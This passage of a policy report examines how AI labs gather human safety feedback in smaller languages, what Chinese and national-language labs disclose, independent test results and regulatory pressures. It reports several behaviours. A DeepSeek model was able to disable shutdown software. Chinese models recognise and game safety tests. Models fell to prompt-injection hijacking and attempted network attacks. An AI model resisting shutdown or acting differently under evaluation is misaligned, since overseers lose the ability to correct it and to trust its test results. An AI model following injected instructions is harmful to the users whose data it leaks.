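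At the launch, the coalition was still working out its governance. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that a secretariat will track what each member has promised. One member, the Coalition on Digital Impact, called on the technology companies in its own announcement to test their systems in low-resource languages, which suggests that the pledge does not already require such testing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, has also promised to track what happens to the summit commitments.

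### Why shared feedback wears out

Shared comparisons go out of date as models change, as Loye and colleagues' fixed pairs did. If a new model would never write either answer in a comparison, learning to prefer one has little effect on what it writes. A 2023 comparison between a poor answer and a dreadful one can't teach a 2026 model to tell an excellent answer from a good one.

Prompts stay useful longer than answers do. The question about the Badjao will be as useful in 2030 as it was in 2024, unless its wording becomes dated. A lab with a small budget would therefore do well to download prompts, have its own model answer them, and pay raters only to compare the new answers. A note from the original writer on why each prompt is harmful would help those raters and would also stay useful.

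Reusing answers can also raise legal problems. Cohere's terms forbid customers from training other models on its models' output. The Aya researchers needed an exception, even though they worked for Cohere. A small lab should check both a collection's licence and who owns the answers in it.

If public test prompts end up in a model's training data, the model can learn the right responses to them without becoming safer in general. Suppose a lab uses the 699 prompts from the joint exercise, and its model has already learned 300 of them. If the model handles all 300 correctly but only 70% of the rest, it will score 83%, and the lab will overestimate how safe it is. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even a translated test may be compromised if the English original has leaked. It recommends keeping some tests private and replacing them regularly.

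Some prompts are too dangerous to publish. A realistic question about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and every translator who handles it could leak it. Export laws may also restrict which countries' experts can see it.

Shared data reflects the people who contribute it. In a survey of OpenAssistant's volunteers, 89% of those who answered were men, and their median age was 26. War can also change who contributes. Peppin and colleagues recall that Aya's Burmese group began with 35 keen volunteers, who withdrew when fighting spread in Myanmar. The project's Armenian coordinator also left because of a conflict, and power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early. Languages spoken in unstable places are therefore likely to drop out of volunteer projects, even though their speakers may badly need reliable information.

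### What a lasting shared network would need

A network of raters that many labs could hire would avoid most of these problems, because the raters could judge the latest answers from each lab's models. The network would need regular work to keep its raters in practice, just as clinical trial sites need a steady supply of trials.

Repeated safety checks could provide that work. At two minutes per answer, one person could read a model's answers to 699 prompts in about 23 hours, and three readers would need 70 hours in all. If six labs each ordered a check four times a year, raters in each language would have about 1,680 hours of work a year, or roughly 12 hours a month for each of 12 raters. Paying them $10 an hour would cost $16,800 a year, or $2,800 per lab. At $50 an hour, it would cost five times as much. Managers, training and new prompts would cost extra.

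The network would also need a host that labs and raters both trust. The Frontier Model Forum suggests government AI institutes as natural partners, because they can bring together native speakers and keep dangerous material secure. However, Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' international network, and a government institute may be a poor judge of answers that criticise the government. Universities could host the raters instead, while an institute keeps the private test questions.

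For languages with speakers in several countries, it would make sense to recruit in more than one country. If fighting or a power failure stopped work in one, work could continue in the others. A Hausa group in both Nigeria and Niger would also cover more of the language's dialects.

Raters and labs would have to agree in advance on who may reuse the judgments. For example, a lab could have sole use of the comparisons on its own model's answers for a year, after which the network would publish them with each rater's verdict. The network could keep new prompts in the private test until replacements were ready, then add them to the public training data. If other labs later paid to use this material, a royalty like Karya's would give the raters a reason to stay.

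## Do AI labs outside the United States use these methods, and what would lead more of them to?

A shared network of raters would need labs willing to pay for it. Many labs outside the United States already use some human feedback, but their technical reports describe relying more and more on AI judges and give few details about safety raters. These labs have little legal or commercial incentive to collect safety feedback in smaller languages.

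### What Chinese labs disclose

The Chinese lab DeepSeek has largely replaced human comparisons with AI feedback. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab dropped the usual reward model. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek prepares rubrics, and the model grades its own answers against them. Reinforcement learning then improves both the model's grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports better results with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its account of the method omits the number of annotators and their languages.

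Human judgments can also reach the final model indirectly. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then had one final model learn from all of them. That training minimises

w₁ × KL(final model, specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(final model, specialist 2) + …

As in RLHF, KL measures how far apart two models' answers are. Each weight w sets how much one specialist influences the final model. If raters helped train one of the specialists, the final model would learn some of their preferences and mistakes, even though nobody had compared the final model's answers.

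Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also has its models judge their own answers, an approach it introduced in *Kimi K2* (2025). According to Nain's notes on that report, also titled *Kimi K2*, the model first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. It then compared its own answers using several sets of rubrics, including one that people had annotated. For red-teaming, one model wrote attacks, another answered them, and a third judged whether each attack had worked.

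Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) mentions human annotation as one source of the examples the model learned to imitate. Moonshot then used judging models to score open-ended answers by Kimi's "internal value criteria". The report's examples of these criteria are helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail, attractive output and strict obedience to instructions. These are mostly qualities that a paying customer would notice, and they don't include harmlessness, though Moonshot may well train for it separately. For the newer Kimi K3, NVIDIA, which offers the model on its own platform, lists the labelling methods as undisclosed.

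Z.ai, the Beijing lab behind the GLM models, gives people a larger role. Its report *GLM-5* (2026) describes three kinds of automatic score for general conversation:

- Fixed rules are precise, but they cover only what a programmer can write down.
- Trained reward models give steady scores, but the model being trained can learn to exploit them.
- Judging models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

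Z.ai combined all three and added answers written by human experts, because training only on a model's own answers tended to make its writing wordy and formulaic. Outside annotation companies helped write maths and science questions, and people filtered role-playing examples in several languages. The stated aims of the conversation training were correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, with no separate aim for safety.

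Z.ai's next models show why a lab's use of post-training is weak evidence of safety. *GLM-5.3*, the card for the model of that name, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai writes that this ability grew faster than the company expected. The card lists scores for coding and hacking but none for safeguards.

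Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3, a system meant to work in 119 languages and dialects, describes a reward model trained on human preference data and used alongside fixed rules and a judging model. Alibaba has since released newer models, so its methods may have changed.

### Mistral and the national-language labs

In 2025, the French lab Mistral described how it trained its reasoning model, Magistral, by rewarding correct answers in maths and code. It also translated a tenth of the problems into six other languages and gave the model a small extra reward for replying in the user's language. A program can check both the answers and the language, so these rewards don't require human raters. The description of Magistral doesn't establish whether Mistral uses raters to train its ordinary chatbots.

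Labs that build models for a national or regional language often start from someone else's work:

- **India:** Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on an open Mistral model. It described training by imitation, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is the model whose sycophancy almost tripled in languages it had not been prepared for.
- **The Gulf:** The developers of Jais, an Arabic and English model from Abu Dhabi, reported in 2023 that they had machine-translated English instruction data into Arabic because there was too little Arabic data.
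- **South Korea:** LG AI Research's 2025 report on EXAONE 4.0, which covers Korean, English and Spanish, describes preference training that rewards better answers and consistent use of one language.
- **Southeast Asia:** The version of SEA-LION that Singapore's government team used for its Singlish experiment had no specific safety training.

These accounts show that national-language labs use imitation and preference training, but they don't show that any lab keeps a pool of local safety raters. The accounts are between one and three years old, and each lab may know far more about its raters than it has published.

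### How much labs publish about safety

Chinese labs publish a good deal about how they train models but much less about how safe the models are. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for 813 of them and a published safety result specific to the model for only 31. Only nine of those results were available by launch.

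The companies may have run private tests. The count also includes years before ChatGPT existed, when few labs anywhere published such results, so the figure for 2026 alone could be higher.

A former US official argues in Just Security that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. The claim about Chinese developers is too sweeping, because the DeepSeek and GLM reports explain a lot about training. American labs, including Anthropic, are also secretive about their raters. A lab in Nairobi that wanted to copy current practice would learn little from either country's leading labs about how to recruit raters.

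### What independent tests found

Outside testers have filled part of the gap, mostly for hacking and other severe risks. The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done much of this work. Four notable results appear in Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

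| Published | Tester | Tested | Main safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | Three DeepSeek models | Far easier to hijack or talk past their safeguards than US models |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 attack-building tasks |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
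| October 2026 | A Chinese AI safety group | DeepSeek's latest model | Safer than earlier versions, but could still disable software meant to shut it down |

In the British and American test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be a harder target.

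The GLM-5.2 results are more mixed than the table suggests. The model resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it was tested against. These attacks hide instructions in emails or documents that an AI agent reads. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American models.

In that last comparison, CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run on their own servers, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files, without any filters Z.ai might add to its own service. The result fairly reflects what a person who downloads the model gets, but it is a poor test of whether Z.ai's safety training is worse than OpenAI's, because the filters may account for part of the difference.

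The testers also have interests. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, so it has a reason to find fault with rival models. Its findings are more credible when they favour a rival, as with GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI depends on American labs for early access to their models. The Chinese group may need good relations with its own government and labs, although it published unflattering results.

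None of these four results shows how safe a model is in Hausa, Swahili or Khmer. The testers concentrate on dangers that could harm their own countries, rather than on risks such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a farmer in Kano.

### What happens when a lab retrains an open model

National-language labs that start from an open model inherit its safety training, but they can damage it without noticing. Upadhayay and Behzadan, whose work Lemofouet and colleagues review, found that training a model on even harmless text in a new language, real or invented, can cause this damage. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that learning the new language interferes with what the model had learned about safety.

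The training objective helps to explain this. A lab that trains a model on Hausa text lowers the model's penalty for predicting Hausa badly. Nothing in that penalty rewards the model for keeping its refusals, so training can overwrite them if doing so helps with Hausa. The lab can add a second term:

total penalty = penalty on the new text + λ × penalty on safety examples

With λ at zero, safety has no effect on training. A larger λ protects safety more, but the model may learn the language more slowly or start to refuse harmless questions. The lab has to find a reasonable value by testing, and it also needs a source of safety examples.

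Other repairs change the model directly. Liang and colleagues, also covered by the review, found a small set of weights that accounts for much of a model's safety behaviour. They used it to make the model respond to harmful requests in weaker languages more as it had learned to in a strong one. In tests across eight languages, this reduced successful attacks in low-resource languages with little effect on general reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues' Soteria adjusts only the components most responsible for harmful answers in each language. Both methods reduce the training needed, but they rely on what the original model learned to treat as harmful.

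A lab should therefore run the same safety test before and after it retrains a model, in both English and the new language. If harmful answers rise in Hausa, for example, but not in English, the model may have started to understand Hausa requests that used to confuse it, and the lab needs Hausa safety data. If they rise in English too, the training has probably damaged the model's safeguards, and putting English safety examples back into the training might fix the problem.

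### What could take the place of market access?

Drug companies followed a common standard because regulators could keep their products off the market. AI labs face several weaker pressures, and none of the main ones requires them to use human feedback.

| Pressure | What it asks for | Must people supply the feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | A safety assessment before some public services launch | No, though a voluntary standard recommends trained raters |
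| EU AI Act | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, adversarial testing | No |
| New York and California laws | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| Illinois law | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 | No |
| Government purchasing | Whatever the buyer specifies | Only if the buyer asks |
| Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not in the published outline |

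China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its 2023 rules require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The safety standard translated by CSET supports that process by setting pass marks for a model's answers. The government is also building a national safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). These measures give labs a strong reason to get certain results in Chinese, but no comparable reason to test how a downloaded model answers users in Kenya, because the filing rules cover services offered to the public in China.

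The European Union has more power over foreign labs, since its rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. Developers of the most powerful models must carry out adversarial testing, which people or software can do. The European Commission can fine developers or ask them to withdraw a model. It acts after a model is released, without the prior approval that drug regulators require.

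American state laws mostly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law, in force from 1 January 2027, covers large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. By CAISI's figures, Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and has doubled its revenue every year since 2022. At that pace it would not pass $500 million until 2028. Larger Chinese companies already earn far more, but the law would not require them to hire speakers of languages such as Hausa.

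Illinois's audit requirement may matter more in time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the state's law as the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large developers. If auditors checked safety claims in each language, a lab that claimed to be safe everywhere would need evidence. It would not need that evidence if auditors checked only whether it had followed its own framework.

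Britain plans to seek the Manchester Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The proposal uses "human oversight" to mean people keeping control of AI systems, not people rating answers. Its independent checks are a more promising way to get more labs to use human feedback. Multilingual G20 members such as India and South Africa could ask for those checks to cover more than English.

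Public purchasing could work without a treaty. In the United States, NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help to evaluate AI when federal agencies buy it. A health ministry in Nigeria could do something similar by requiring good results in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Suppose a contract would bring a lab $500,000 in profit, and a pool of Hausa raters cost $45,000, the lower figure in the earlier budget. The pool would pay for itself if it raised the lab's chance of winning by nine percentage points:

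0.09 × $500,000 = $45,000

Few fines would change that calculation. New York's fines are for breaking its disclosure and reporting rules, so better answers in Hausa would barely reduce a lab's risk of being fined.

Ordinary customers have not demanded much safety so far. Digital Watch reports that by the time CAISI published its critical findings, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. People evidently did not wait for safety results before using a capable free model. Business customers may be stricter about hijacking, because an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email could leak their data. But a bank's wish to protect its own files gives it no reason to pay for raters who can recognise a rumour that endangers a minority.

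Some Chinese labs have become more cautious without a clear legal order. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that DeepSeek has published a risk policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax has kept some of its new model's abilities out of the public version. Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in presenting Chinese firms as responsible. Still, these steps suggest that public attention and fear of misuse can change what labs do. So far, the steps address hacking and other large-scale dangers, for which a lab needs security experts more than raters in many languages.

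### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Some kinds of spread are much easier in AI than in medicine. A drug company has to manufacture every pill, but a lab can give away copies of a model at almost no cost, and its safety training can reach every lab that downloads one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was downloaded 410,074 times in a single month, according to its model card. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because Z.ai can't recall files on other people's computers the way a drug company can recall a faulty batch. CAISI notes that people who run such a model themselves can also remove or get around its safeguards.

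Models also change much faster than drugs. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. At that pace, a lab could release nine or ten models in the roughly 19 months that a recent addition to Good Clinical Practice took to go from draft to final text. Outside testers can work quickly, and UK AISI and CAISI published their first findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release. But ratings of one model's answers soon become outdated, and a rule that names a particular training method may be obsolete before it takes effect. Fast releases also help safety, because a lab that discovers a dangerous answer can correct its next version within weeks.

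Raters are much cheaper to reach than trial participants because they can work for a lab on another continent, while a trial site must be where the patients are. A foreign lab can therefore use Nigerian raters without leaving any organisation behind in Nigeria, as some contract research firms did with trial staff. A university in Kano that pays $10 an hour may lose its best people to a company abroad that pays $50. Speakers who emigrated years ago are easy to hire online, but they may not know current insults.

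The lack of a licence requirement has mixed effects too. A small lab can release a safer Hausa model without first paying for years of trials, which helps new methods spread. But a careless lab can release its model just as easily. In medicine, companies must pay for good evidence before they can sell anything. An AI lab that pays for safety raters in 30 languages has a cost its competitors can avoid, and most users will never know the difference.

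The first three differences mostly make the methods cheaper to adopt, but they also make the results harder to control. The missing licence gives labs less reason to adopt them. This may be why preference training, which improves products, spread around the world within a few years, while safety feedback in smaller languages did not.

### Should labs be free to choose other methods?

There is a good case for letting labs choose their own training method. If a lab can make its model safe in Khmer without Khmer raters, for example, users are no worse off. A law written in 2022 might have required about 40 raters and a reward model, since that was the best-known method. DeepSeek now reports better results with other methods, and MPO cut harmful answers in Swahili with only 100 English comparisons and their translations. Requiring human comparisons could also force labs to buy poor ones from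 exhausted, badly paid workers, and would favour large companies that already have suppliers.

Drug regulation offers some support for this view. Regulators tell companies how to collect evidence that a drug works, but let them discover it any way they like, even by accident. The equivalent for AI would set rules for testing and leave labs free to choose how they train their models.

Judging a model only by results is unreliable because it can behave differently during a test. In a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American ones, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The reasoning of one model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, described a scenario as probably fictional. A test can also miss harms its writers didn't anticipate. Even when labs are free to choose their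 training method, it is therefore useful to have some information about the training, such as who wrote the rubrics and which languages the judging model was checked in.

Testing also needs people, because someone who knows the language has to check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. For the government institutes' joint test, the roughly 70 hours of reading per language would cost $700 at $10 an hour, or $3,500 at $50. A government could require such a test in each of its main languages without telling labs how to train their models. Only the labs that failed would have to decide whether local raters were the best way to improve.
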